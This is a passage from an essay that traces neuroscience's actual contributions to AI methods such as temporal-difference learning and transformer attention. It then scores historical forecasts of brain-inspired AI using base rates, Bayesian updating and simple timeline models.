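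V ← V + α(λ − V)

where α sets the speed of learning. This explains why an animal that already expects food after a light learns almost nothing about a tone that starts to accompany the light. No surprise is left for the tone to explain. But the rule treats a whole trial as one event. It cannot explain how a light that only ever precedes a tone comes to predict the food that follows the tone.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Rich Sutton formalised in 1988, solves this by learning from the difference between successive predictions:

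V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ the next one and r the reward received between them. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error. The program can learn before the final outcome is known, because it uses its own later prediction as a provisional answer.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food worth 1 arrives. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and start both predictions at zero:

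| Trial | Error when the tone follows the light | New V(light) | Error when the food arrives | New V(tone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Over repeated trials, the prediction spreads backwards from the food to the tone and then to the light, and the values of both cues approach 1. After that, a light that comes on unexpectedly raises the prediction from 0 to 1, an error of +1. The food is now fully expected, so it produces an error of 0. If the food does not arrive, the error is −1.

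In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed the same pattern in neurons that release dopamine. At first the neurons fired when the monkey received juice. After training they fired at the signal that predicted juice and not at the juice itself, and when the juice did not come they paused at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted this as a TD error in 1997. It is one of the best matches between an algorithm and the brain that anyone has found, but the algorithm came first:

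| Year | Event | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Arthur Samuel's draughts program adjusts its estimate of a position towards its estimate later in the game | Computing |
| 1960 | Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff publish an error-correcting rule of the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's | Engineering |
| 1972 | Rescorla and Wagner publish their rule | Animal psychology |
| 1981 | Sutton and Andrew Barto publish their first major paper on conditioning | Computing and psychology |
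| 1988 | Sutton formalises TD learning | Computing |
| 1990 | Sutton and Barto use TD learning to explain conditioning | Computing and psychology |
| 1997 | Schultz, Dayan and Montague match TD errors to dopamine | Neuroscience |

Zador and colleagues cite the 1997 dopamine paper among the insights that inspired reinforcement learning, but it came too late to have inspired the core algorithm. Their claim is better supported for the work of Rescorla and Wagner, which Sutton and Barto knew well.

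Gershman doubts that even the animal experiments contributed much to TD learning. Sutton and Barto worked from largely the same experiments in 1981 and in 1990. If the data had been enough to suggest TD learning, he argues, they should have found it in 1981. They found it only after working out exactly what problem a learner has to solve. His argument is persuasive about the final step, but he may undervalue the earlier ones. The conditioning experiments gave Sutton and Barto a reason to think about predictions that unfold over time and a set of results that a good rule had to reproduce.

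Temporal-difference (TD) learning drew on the study of behaviour. Rescorla and Wagner needed no recordings from neurons to develop their model of conditioning, so TD learning is weak support for a forecast that wiring diagrams or more detailed recordings will produce the next algorithm. Similarly, Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for robots in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published the best-known evidence that sleeping rats replay their routes.

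TD learning has also become less central to mainstream AI. DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games was based on it, but several recent language models were trained with reinforcement learning that does not use it. For example, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 has the model write several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average, so the method does not need to learn a value for each step.

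### Attention in transformers

A transformer represents each word by three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it compares that word's query q with the key k of every word in view, and uses the results to mix their values v:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The product q·k multiplies matching entries in the two lists and adds the results, and d is the length of each list. For the word "it" in "the dog left the road because it was tired", if d is 4 and q·k is 4 for "dog" and 0 for "road", dividing by √d gives scaled scores of 2 and 0. If these were the only two words, "dog" would get e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 88% of the weight, and "road" would get about 12%.

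Attention in a transformer differs from what psychologists call attention. A person looking for a friend in a crowd is guided by goals and expectations to process part of the scene more fully and neglect the rest, which saves effort. A transformer's attention adds work because it scores the relationship between every pair of words, up to a million pairs for a text of 1,000 words. It is also awkward to implement with neurons, according to The Transmitter's essay. Most operations in a neural network multiply signals by stored weights, much as a synapse scales its input, but attention multiplies signals by other signals.

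Some earlier attention methods were closer to biological attention. In 2010 Hugo Larochelle and Hinton trained a network that processed a picture through a series of small glimpses, as a moving eye does. Zador and colleagues cite this work when they describe attention-based networks as "loosely inspired" by the brain.

The transformer's attention mechanism came more directly from machine translation. Translation networks in 2014 encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it, and they handled long sentences poorly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern with Bengio, designed a network that could refer back to the source words as it produced the translation. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made public, Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came partly from school translation exercises, in which his gaze moved back and forth between the two texts. He had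 named his model after searching, and Bengio added the word "attention" in a late draft. Human attention therefore slightly influenced the design as well as the name, though through Bahdanau's memory of schoolwork rather than a finding about the brain.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, also made language networks less like the brain. Most earlier ones were recurrent, meaning they carried an internal state from word to word, somewhat as cortical circuits do. They were hard to train because an error signal had to travel back through every step. A signal that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls below 0.003% of its original strength after 100 steps. The transformer dropped recurrence, labeled each word with its position, and processed all the words of a training text at once, which suited GPUs.

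Other parts of a modern language model have mixed origins:

| Part | Where it came from | Debt to brains or animals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple units with adjustable connections | McCulloch and Pitts, 1943; Rosenblatt, 1958 | Direct |
| Predicting the next word | Claude Shannon's information theory, 1948 | None |
| Backpropagation | Calculus and control engineering | None direct |
| Adam, a widely used rule for setting the size of each weight change | Numerical optimisation, 2014 | None |
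| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that very deep networks can learn | Image recognition, 2015 | None direct |
| Training on human ratings or checked answers | Reinforcement learning | Partly animal psychology |

People who list brain-inspired methods often take a method's resemblance to the brain as evidence that it came from neuroscience. The Transmitter's otherwise sceptical essay, for example, includes dropout, the random switching-off of units, and compares it to synapses failing to transmit. But Hinton said that part of the idea came from his bank, which kept moving its tellers around, he supposed, to stop them conspiring. He and his colleagues also compared dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

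### What citations show

Citations are a less anecdotal measure of influence. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed AI papers from 1950 onwards and found that modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In a summary, one of the researchers also noted a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science".

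In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra found that the connection between the two fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He concluded that recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little" in its machinery and operating principles, but added that the brain is still the only known system with fully general intelligence.

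Two other studies are sometimes relevant to this debate, but both start from the neuroscience literature. They therefore show how neuroscientists use AI and offer little evidence of what leading AI systems took from neuroscience. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, found that AI and neuroscience are still growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative diseases. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) analyses articles published between 1970 and 2019.

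Duarte's analysis drew two objections, which appear in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* collection. One is that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and that it is better to follow the people who carried ideas between the fields. This is partly right, since a researcher who adds a convolutional layer to a network rarely cites Hubel and Wiesel. NeurIPS, now a major machine learning conference, began as a small gathering of computational neuroscientists, according to *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023). Rumelhart was a psychologist and Hinton studied psychology. But a person's training does not show where an idea came from, as Hinton's bank tellers illustrate, and citations can also overestimate influence, as with the dopamine paper.

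The other objection is that the number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising. Their influence could still be shrinking. If such papers doubled while AI papers as a whole quadrupled, their share would halve.

People who know both fields also describe them as separating. Olin-Ammentorp, who wants neuromorphic engineering to succeed, writes that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biological computing. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist and one of Zador's 26 co-signatories, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta. In October 2026 he discussed the two fields' "divergent paths" in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, an interview in The Transmitter. The magazine's caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term.

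### The version that survives

There is good evidence that the study of nerve cells and animals gave AI a few very general ideas, most of them early, which engineers reworked into methods that performed well, but not that neuroscience was essential to AI's main advances. Nobody can know how AI would have developed without Hubel and Wiesel or Rescorla and Wagner, but Samuel's draughts program, Widrow's learning rule and sliding image filters show that engineers were often close to the same ideas in other ways.

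The premise about the future has less evidence to support it. Zador and colleagues themselves say the greatest challenge will be identifying which details of the brain matter for AI. Neuroscientists have collected far more data since the 1990s than in all the decades before, yet most of the concepts that mainstream AI has borrowed from neuroscience predate the 1990s.

An advocate could argue that it may be too early to judge what recent neuroscience is worth, since fifty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's paper on complex cells and the 2012 ImageNet result. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't help forecasters, because with the same delay a discovery made in 2026 would not transform AI until the 2070s.

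Hassabis and Gershman largely agree on a limited use for neuroscience. When engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, as happened with TD learning, the match is a reason to keep working on it. Gershman calls this convergence and stresses that a good algorithm does not need it. Engineers have used backpropagation for forty years without such a match.

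## Scoring the forecasts together

Neuroscience's past contributions are weak evidence of where the next advance in AI will come from, and the forecasts themselves provide a more direct test. Eight forecasts that a brain-inspired approach would make the decisive advance are old enough to score. Two came true, decades later, and both were about networks of simple units. The other six, about brain-like chips, brain simulation and theories of the cortex, have failed so far. Based on this record, a similar claim has a 10% to 33% chance of coming true, depending on how the forecasts are counted.

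### The scorecard

The table below sorts 23 forecasts by kind. Besides forecasts of overtaking, a niche or a stall, it includes milestones, which are forecasts that a machine, simulation or theory will reach a stated goal. Overtaking here also includes becoming the leading hardware for AI or producing a thinking machine. "Against" means the forecaster expected a brain-inspired approach to disappoint.

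Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the most accurate of these forecasts. In 1963 he called simulating the brain neuron by neuron important in the long run, but expected no spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). He reasoned that simulated networks had a few thousand neurons at most, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion. Networks did disappoint for the next twenty years. But their revival in 1986 came from a training method, not from new knowledge of nerve cells, so he gets only partial credit for predicting what would bring progress.

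Fodor and Pylyshyn did not make an explicit forecast. But *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) recommends looking for the observable result that someone who accepts a philosophical argument should expect. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies that networks will not handle "Mary loves Paul" and "Paul loves Mary" systematically unless someone builds symbols into them.

| Forecaster | Kind | Claim | Due | Direction | Date | Mechanism |
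|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | Overtaking | Perceptrons will read, obey speech and help to translate it | None | Right | – | Partly right |
| Shannon, 1963 | Against | Simulated neurons will bring no spectacular results for a decade or two | 1973–83 | Right | Right | Partly right |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Against | Training several layers will prove sterile | None | Wrong | – | – |
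| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | Against | Networks without built-in symbols will not be systematic | None | Wrong | – | – |
| Lupo, 1988 | Overtaking | Neural networks will be the next major advance in computing | "Next" | Right | Wrong, if "next" is a date | Mostly right |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 1988 | Against | Networks will find a niche and replace nothing | None | Wrong | – | – |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 1988 | Milestone | 10¹² interconnects per second | 1993–94 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
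| Mead, 1990 | Stall | Digital chips will become only 100 times more efficient | None | Wrong | – | – |
| Mead, 1990 | Overtaking | Analog systems on whole wafers will make the fullest use of silicon | 2000–10 | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| DARPA, 2008 | Milestone | Ten billion neurons on one kilowatt | None | Not reached | – | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Milestone | Human brain emulation, if electrical models are enough | 2050 | Open | Open | Open |
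| Markram, 2009 | Overtaking | A simulated human brain that can talk | 2019 | Wrong so far | Wrong | – |
| Modha, 2009 | Milestone | A human-scale simulation in nearly real time | 2019 | Right on size, not on speed | Size early, speed late | Right on size |
| Human Brain Project, 2013 | Milestone | The whole human brain simulated | 2023 | Not reached | Wrong | – |
| IBM, 2014 | Niche | Chips like TrueNorth could transform mobile devices | None | Wrong so far | – | – |
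| Hawkins, 2014 | Milestone | The principles of the cortex worked out | 2019 | Wrong so far | Wrong | – |
| Hawkins, 2014 | Overtaking | His approach will overtake deep learning | None | Wrong so far | – | – |
| IARPA, 2016 | Overtaking | Algorithms from cortical circuits will transform machine learning | 2021, if the programme's end was the deadline | Wrong so far | Wrong | – |
| Intel, 2019 | Milestone | A system with 100 million neurons | End of 2019 | Right | Wrong, by three months | Right |
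| Gartner, March 2020 | Overtaking | Neuromorphic chips will displace GPUs | 2025 | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Gartner, October 2020 | Overtaking | A "digital wall" will force a shift to new paradigms | 2025 | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Hawkins, 2021 | Overtaking | Only machines with cortex-like maps will be truly intelligent | None | Open | – | Open |
| Zador and colleagues, 2022 | Overtaking | Understanding neural computation will bring the next revolution in AI | None | Open | – | Open |

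A dash means that the mark does not apply.

The deadlines for eleven of these forecasts have passed. Only Shannon's forecast, that not much would happen, was fully correct and on time.

Forecasters did best when the outcome depended on building bigger machines. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of progress grind, meaning that enough money and labour will usually deliver it. They contrast it with insight, which depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Project managers can estimate from experience how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. The three milestones that engineers at least partly reached, those of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Modha and Intel, all concerned the size or speed of hardware. Hawkins's theory and the Human Brain Project's simulation needed discoveries about the brain that nobody has made.

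Forecasts of overtaking are also hard to get right because they name a method. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, argues that it is probably easier to predict what technology will be able to do than how it will do it, since economic incentives mostly reward the result. Rosenblatt earned much of his credit for predicting abilities, such as the ability to read and to obey speech, while Gartner's forecast depended on a particular kind of chip.

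Sceptics also have a poor record, as only one of their four forecasts against a brain-inspired approach was correct. Minsky and Papert, Fodor and Pylyshyn, and DARPA's panels all underestimated neural networks. The 800 scientists who protested against the Human Brain Project in 2014 were right about it, but their letter criticised the project without making a forecast.

### The base rate

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. The raw share can mislead when there are few cases. Zero successes in eight attempts, for example, would imply that success is impossible. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century avoids this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

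chance that the next forecast comes true = (hits + 1) / (forecasts + 2)

With no cases at all, the rule gives one half.

Eight overtaking forecasts either had a deadline that has passed or are at least ten years old: Rosenblatt's, Lupo's, Mead's, Markram's, IARPA's, Gartner's two, and Hawkins's from 2014. Rosenblatt's barely qualifies, because AI hardly had a mainstream to overtake in 1958. If a forecast must come true by its deadline, or within ten years if it has none, all eight failed, and Laplace's rule of succession gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 10%. If late successes count, Rosenblatt's and Lupo's forecasts came true with the rise of neural networks, and the rule gives (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 30%.

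This method counts one event twice, since the success of deep networks after 2012 vindicated both Rosenblatt and Lupo. Gartner's two forecasts overlap in the same way. Counting independent technical programmes is fairer, and there are four: learning networks, brain-like chips, brain simulation and theories of the cortex.

| Cases counted | Hits | Cases | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, on time only | 0 | 8 | 10% |
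| Forecasts, including late successes | 2 | 8 | 30% |
| Programmes, on time only | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| Programmes, including late successes | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| Forecasts, without learning networks | 0 | 6 | 13% |
| Programmes, without learning networks | 0 | 3 | 20% |

Counting four failed programmes instead of eight failed forecasts raises the figure from 10% to 17%, but only because the imaginary cases carry more weight when there are fewer real ones. Splitting the theories of the cortex into Numenta's work and IARPA's, which shared an idea but had separate budgets, lowers the 17% to 14% and the 33% to 29%.

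The starting point matters even more. One half is generous for claims of overtaking, because many methods compete to become the mainstream and few can succeed. Someone who expected one programme in ten to succeed could add one imaginary hit and nine imaginary misses. The estimate from the four programmes would then be 2/14, or 14%, if neural networks count as a hit, and 1/14, or 7%, if they don't.

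Neural networks should count as a success, because their advocates in 1958 and 1988 justified them by their likeness to the brain. But a programme that now proposes to replace deep networks with something closer to the brain has more in common with the three that failed. The last two rows, 13% and 20%, are therefore a better guide to its chances. They are only a rough guide, because three programmes in a row would fail one time in eight even if each had an even chance of success. The figures also have no time limit, and the one success took over half a century.

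### What larger groups expected

Most of the forecasters in the table were advocates who had chosen to speak in public. Polls can reach people who would never have volunteered a forecast.

In 2006, AI researchers gathered at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the meeting that gave the field its name. They answered multiple-choice questions about the future of AI, and Müller and Bostrom published some of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Two questions asked when people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought. One was about the brain's basic operations (mental steps), and the other was about its architecture (how it organises control). Another question asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence.

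| Answer | Brain's basic operations (89 votes) | Brain's architecture (110 votes) | Machines simulate all of intelligence (123 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years, or already | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 10% | 14% | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 21% | 22% | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 29% | 40% | 41% |
| Never | 21% | 14% | 41% |

Only a small minority expected to understand the brain by 2016, and they were wrong. When Markram promised a talking simulation within ten years, he was much more optimistic than most of this audience had been three years earlier.

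The voters also expected neuroscience to reach its goal before AI did. Nearly half thought people would understand the brain's architecture within 50 years, but only 19% thought machines would simulate all of intelligence in that time. The two questions set different standards, and simulating "every other aspect" of intelligence is a demanding one. But AI has advanced much faster than the understanding of the brain since 2006, so the voters may well have been wrong about the order.

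Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses. One question asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many as they liked. The three approaches that draw most directly on the brain come first in this table:

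| Approach | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| The study of the mind (cognitive science) | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |

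The difference between 42.0% and 39.6% is about four people, which is too small to conclude that experts backed neuroscience over neural networks. Respondents ticked almost five boxes each on average, so a tick showed little commitment. The options also overlapped. Deep learning as it developed combines neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, so someone who foresaw it exactly would have ticked three boxes, none of which was the most popular.

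The answers were also noisy. About 30 people ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, yet only two answered "never" when asked next for the year by which it would have a 10% chance of existing.

Whole brain emulation was the only option on which the groups differed significantly. Forty-six percent of the respondents from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) chose it, compared with none of the 29 from a list of the most-cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of those conferences and hosted the other, and Bostrom had co-written the 2008 roadmap for emulation. A different mix of respondents could therefore have produced a very different average.

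The answers show which ideas these respondents found promising just after the 2012 ImageNet result, and neural networks did not yet stand out. They don't show how likely respondents thought any approach was to overtake the others, or when. The word "contribute" is also so vague that respondents could later defend almost any choice. Müller and Bostrom included the question mainly to make people think before they gave dates, and wrote that "the particular options are not of much significance". They found no relevant connection between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

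In a smaller poll at an earlier Oxford conference, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey*) asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. This was a better question than the larger poll's because its answers were mutually exclusive. Of the 32 people who answered, eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected one as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. The split did not differ significantly from an even one. Twenty of the 32 therefore expected at least substantial inspiration from biology. Today's leading systems fit that description only if the loose idea of a neural network counts as substantial inspiration.

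### Testing the record for bias

People easily remember spectacular failures and tend to exaggerate them. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon is often quoted for predicting in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. Muehlhauser found that Simon had also expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, such as those that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. The famous optimists may not have been typical either. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists in which about a third expected human-level intelligence in about 20 years, a third in about 50, and a third later still. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that a large collection of published predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980.

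If four correct forecasts have been forgotten, including them would raise the 30% figure to 50%. The 33% figure for programmes could only fall, because the one brain-inspired approach that has overtaken the mainstream is well known, so any programme missing from the count must have failed. Four more failures would lower that figure to 20%.

Some forecasts were partly requests for money, and people with a stake in the approach made six of the eight overtaking forecasts. The same problem has occurred elsewhere in AI. Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce his field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", according to Muehlhauser. A promise made to win funding is poor evidence of what a researcher privately believes, so its failure is weaker evidence about the science than the failure of a sincere forecast would be.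 But Gartner, which did not sell neuromorphic chips, was just as wrong. The next claim will probably also come from someone who needs funding, so the record of public promises is a suitable comparison.

A method can also lose the label "brain-inspired" once it succeeds, which would leave only failures under that name. Classifying each method by how its advocates justified it at the time avoids this problem for neural networks, but borrowed components are harder to count. The convolutional network and temporal-difference learning both owe something to the study of brains or animals, but the table contains no forecast of either. Counting convolutional networks as a fifth programme and a second success would raise the 33% figure to 43%. However, this would count the same success twice, because they overtook other methods of image recognition as part of the general rise of neural networks. The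 scorecard understates how useful neuroscience has been to AI because it measures only whether brain-inspired approaches took over, not whether they helped.

Vague forecasts make the record look better than it is. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that past long-range forecasts are hard to learn much from, partly because forecasters often stated them too imprecisely to judge. A forecast without a deadline can come true but can never definitely fail. Of the eight overtaking forecasts, five had a deadline, and all five failed. Two of the three without a firm deadline came true. If Lupo had promised his major advance within ten years, he would have been wrong in 1998.

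### Comparison with other AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI in general have often failed too. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 27% of AI researchers' predictions and 54% of AGI researchers' put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away.

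Even the corrected data come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a cleaned-up version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, people interviewed by one blogger, and a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s.

Forecasts in favour of brain-inspired AI tend to have shorter deadlines. Of the ten whose deadlines have passed, eight were for five to ten years ahead. In some cases this was the length of the funding, which was ten years for the Human Brain Project and five for IARPA's programme.

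Forecasts with short deadlines can still come true. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the following twelve months, and of 69 made from 2018 to 2025 it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Laplace's rule gives an estimated success rate of (33 + 1)/(69 + 2) = 48%, well above any of the figures for brain-inspired approaches. The comparison is not quite fair, because the report selects events that could plausibly happen within a year, while the mainstream method rarely changes.

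Forecasters may do better when they rely on an explicit model. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models outperform their judgement. As a small example, Modha and Markram both made forecasts for 2019, and Modha, who extrapolated from measured computer speeds, came much closer.

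Mainstream AI also had a period of excessive optimism, which Muehlhauser dates to 1956–1973. In 1962, for instance, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978.

Recent forecasts have mostly made the opposite error and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution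 to one of those problems in September 2026.

In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

One forecast for 2025 was almost exact. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecaster expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and that AI scored 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's evidence covers only a year and a half, so it does not show that people always underestimate AI.

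The forecasts of overtaking failed partly because several forecasters misjudged mainstream methods at least as badly as the ones they favoured. Mead expected digital chips to become only 100 times more efficient, Hawkins called deep learning a refinement of old technology, and Gartner expected traditional computing to reach a limit. Even if brain-like chips and cortical algorithms had developed on schedule, they would have faced much stronger competition than these forecasters expected.

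## What the record implies for AI timelines

Many people who expect neuroscience to transform AI also have a view about when AI will do almost all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Some argue that this must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, a method different in kind from today's. The record of brain-inspired forecasts is a good reason to doubt that neuroscience will supply that paradigm. It is much weaker evidence about the date, which depends on whether current methods will stall and how soon methods from any field could replace them.

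### Taking the claim apart

Consider the claim that advanced AI will come from a brain-inspired successor to deep learning, and that someone will find this successor by 2035. It combines three predictions:

- **Stall:** current methods will stop short of advanced AI.
- **Replacement:** if they do, someone will find a method that works by 2035.
- **Source:** if someone does, the method will come from neuroscience.

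The chance that the whole claim is true is the product

P(stall) × P(replacement, given a stall) × P(neuroscience, given both)

Suppose the three predictions have probabilities of 40%, 50% and 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but multiplying them gives the whole claim a probability of 4%. Even someone who thinks each prediction is fairly likely, at 70%, should give the whole claim only 34%.

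The record is most useful for judging where the next change in mainstream AI will come from. The mainstream has changed three times since symbolic AI dominated the field. Statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in the 1990s, deep networks displaced other statistical methods after 2012, and transformers displaced other deep networks after 2017. Only the 2012 change came from a brain-inspired programme, and none came from a close copy of the brain or a theory of the cortex. Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next change will come from a brain-inspired programme at (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 40% if loosely inspired networks count, and (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 20% if they don't. The lower figure suits the claim that deep networks must give way to something closer to the brain. With only three cases, either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

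The record offers little evidence about whether language models will stop improving. Mead expected digital chips to stop becoming more efficient and Gartner expected a "digital wall", and both were wrong, but they were forecasting hardware. A mainstream method can stall, as hand-written rules did.

If the chance that the replacement comes from neuroscience were 40% instead of 20%, the probability of the whole claim would double to 8%. But the chance that current methods stall and *some* replacement arrives by 2035 would still be 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive depends on that 20% and on the chance that current methods succeed on their own. Someone could therefore dismiss every brain-inspired programme and hardly change their timeline, unless they also thought that neuroscience was the only possible source of a replacement.

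### What an advocate's confidence is worth

Researchers who say that a brain-inspired breakthrough is near are often experts, so their confidence ought to count for something. Bayes' rule shows how much. If H is the hypothesis that a brain-inspired method will overtake the mainstream this decade, and E is the fact that a prominent advocate confidently predicts a breakthrough, then

odds of H after hearing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

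The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, because it would have appeared either way.

The forecasts already scored give a rough estimate of how much a confident prediction should raise the probability that a brain-inspired method will overtake the mainstream in a given decade. Of the eight decades from the 1950s to the 2020s, this happened only in the 2010s. In five of the other seven (the 1950s, 1980s, 1990s, 2000s and, so far, the 2020s), at least one forecaster confidently predicted it. The probability of such a prediction in a decade when no brain-inspired method overtakes the mainstream is therefore about 5/7, or 71%. The probability in a decade when one does can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.71, or 1.4. Someone who began with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of at most 1.4 to 9, which is 13%.

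The true ratio is probably lower, since a longer search would find confident forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s too. It also depends on who makes the forecast. Another promise from an advocate who has promised a breakthrough every five years provides no information, but a long-standing sceptic's change of mind does. The same discount applies to heads of AI companies who are confident that current methods will suffice.

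Results can be far more informative. Suppose a brain-inspired system beat the leading models on a broad set of new tests. If the chance of that were 30% when a takeover was coming and 2% otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 15, and the same 10% probability would rise to 63%.

### How much the date moves

A timeline that allows for both possibilities is a weighted average:

F(y) = (1 − w) · F_current(y) + w · F_shift(y)

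F(y) is the chance that advanced AI exists by the end of year y, and w is the chance that it needs a new paradigm. F_current is the timeline if current methods suffice, and F_shift is the timeline if they don't. Neuroscience matters only if it changes how soon a new paradigm is likely, since it is not itself a term in the formula.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggests a simple way to estimate F_shift in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Lindy's Law is the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The last advance as large as the transformer came nine years ago, so the median wait for another is nine years. For one as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it is sixteen. His figures fit the formula

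chance of a new paradigm within t years = t / (T + t)

which follows if today is a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs. With T = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years. With T = 16, it does so after a little over five.

The table below uses T = 16 because a brain-like successor would be at least as large a change as deep learning. The numbers in the column for current methods are invented to represent the view of someone who expects those methods to succeed quickly if they succeed at all.

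| By the end of | Current methods suffice | New paradigm needed | F with w = 0.2 | F with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 6% | 25% | 16% |
| 2030 | 70% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 2035 | 90% | 36% | 79% | 58% |
| 2040 | 95% | 47% | 85% | 66% |

Tripling w from 0.2 to 0.6 moves the median date from early 2030 to late 2033, a smaller delay than people usually have in mind when they say AI needs a new paradigm. The later dates move much more. Even if current methods were certain to succeed in every case where they can, F would not reach 90% until 2042 with w = 0.2, or 2106 with w = 0.6. Someone who strongly believes AI needs a new paradigm should therefore be much less sure that advanced AI will come by mid-century, but should still take 2030 seriously.

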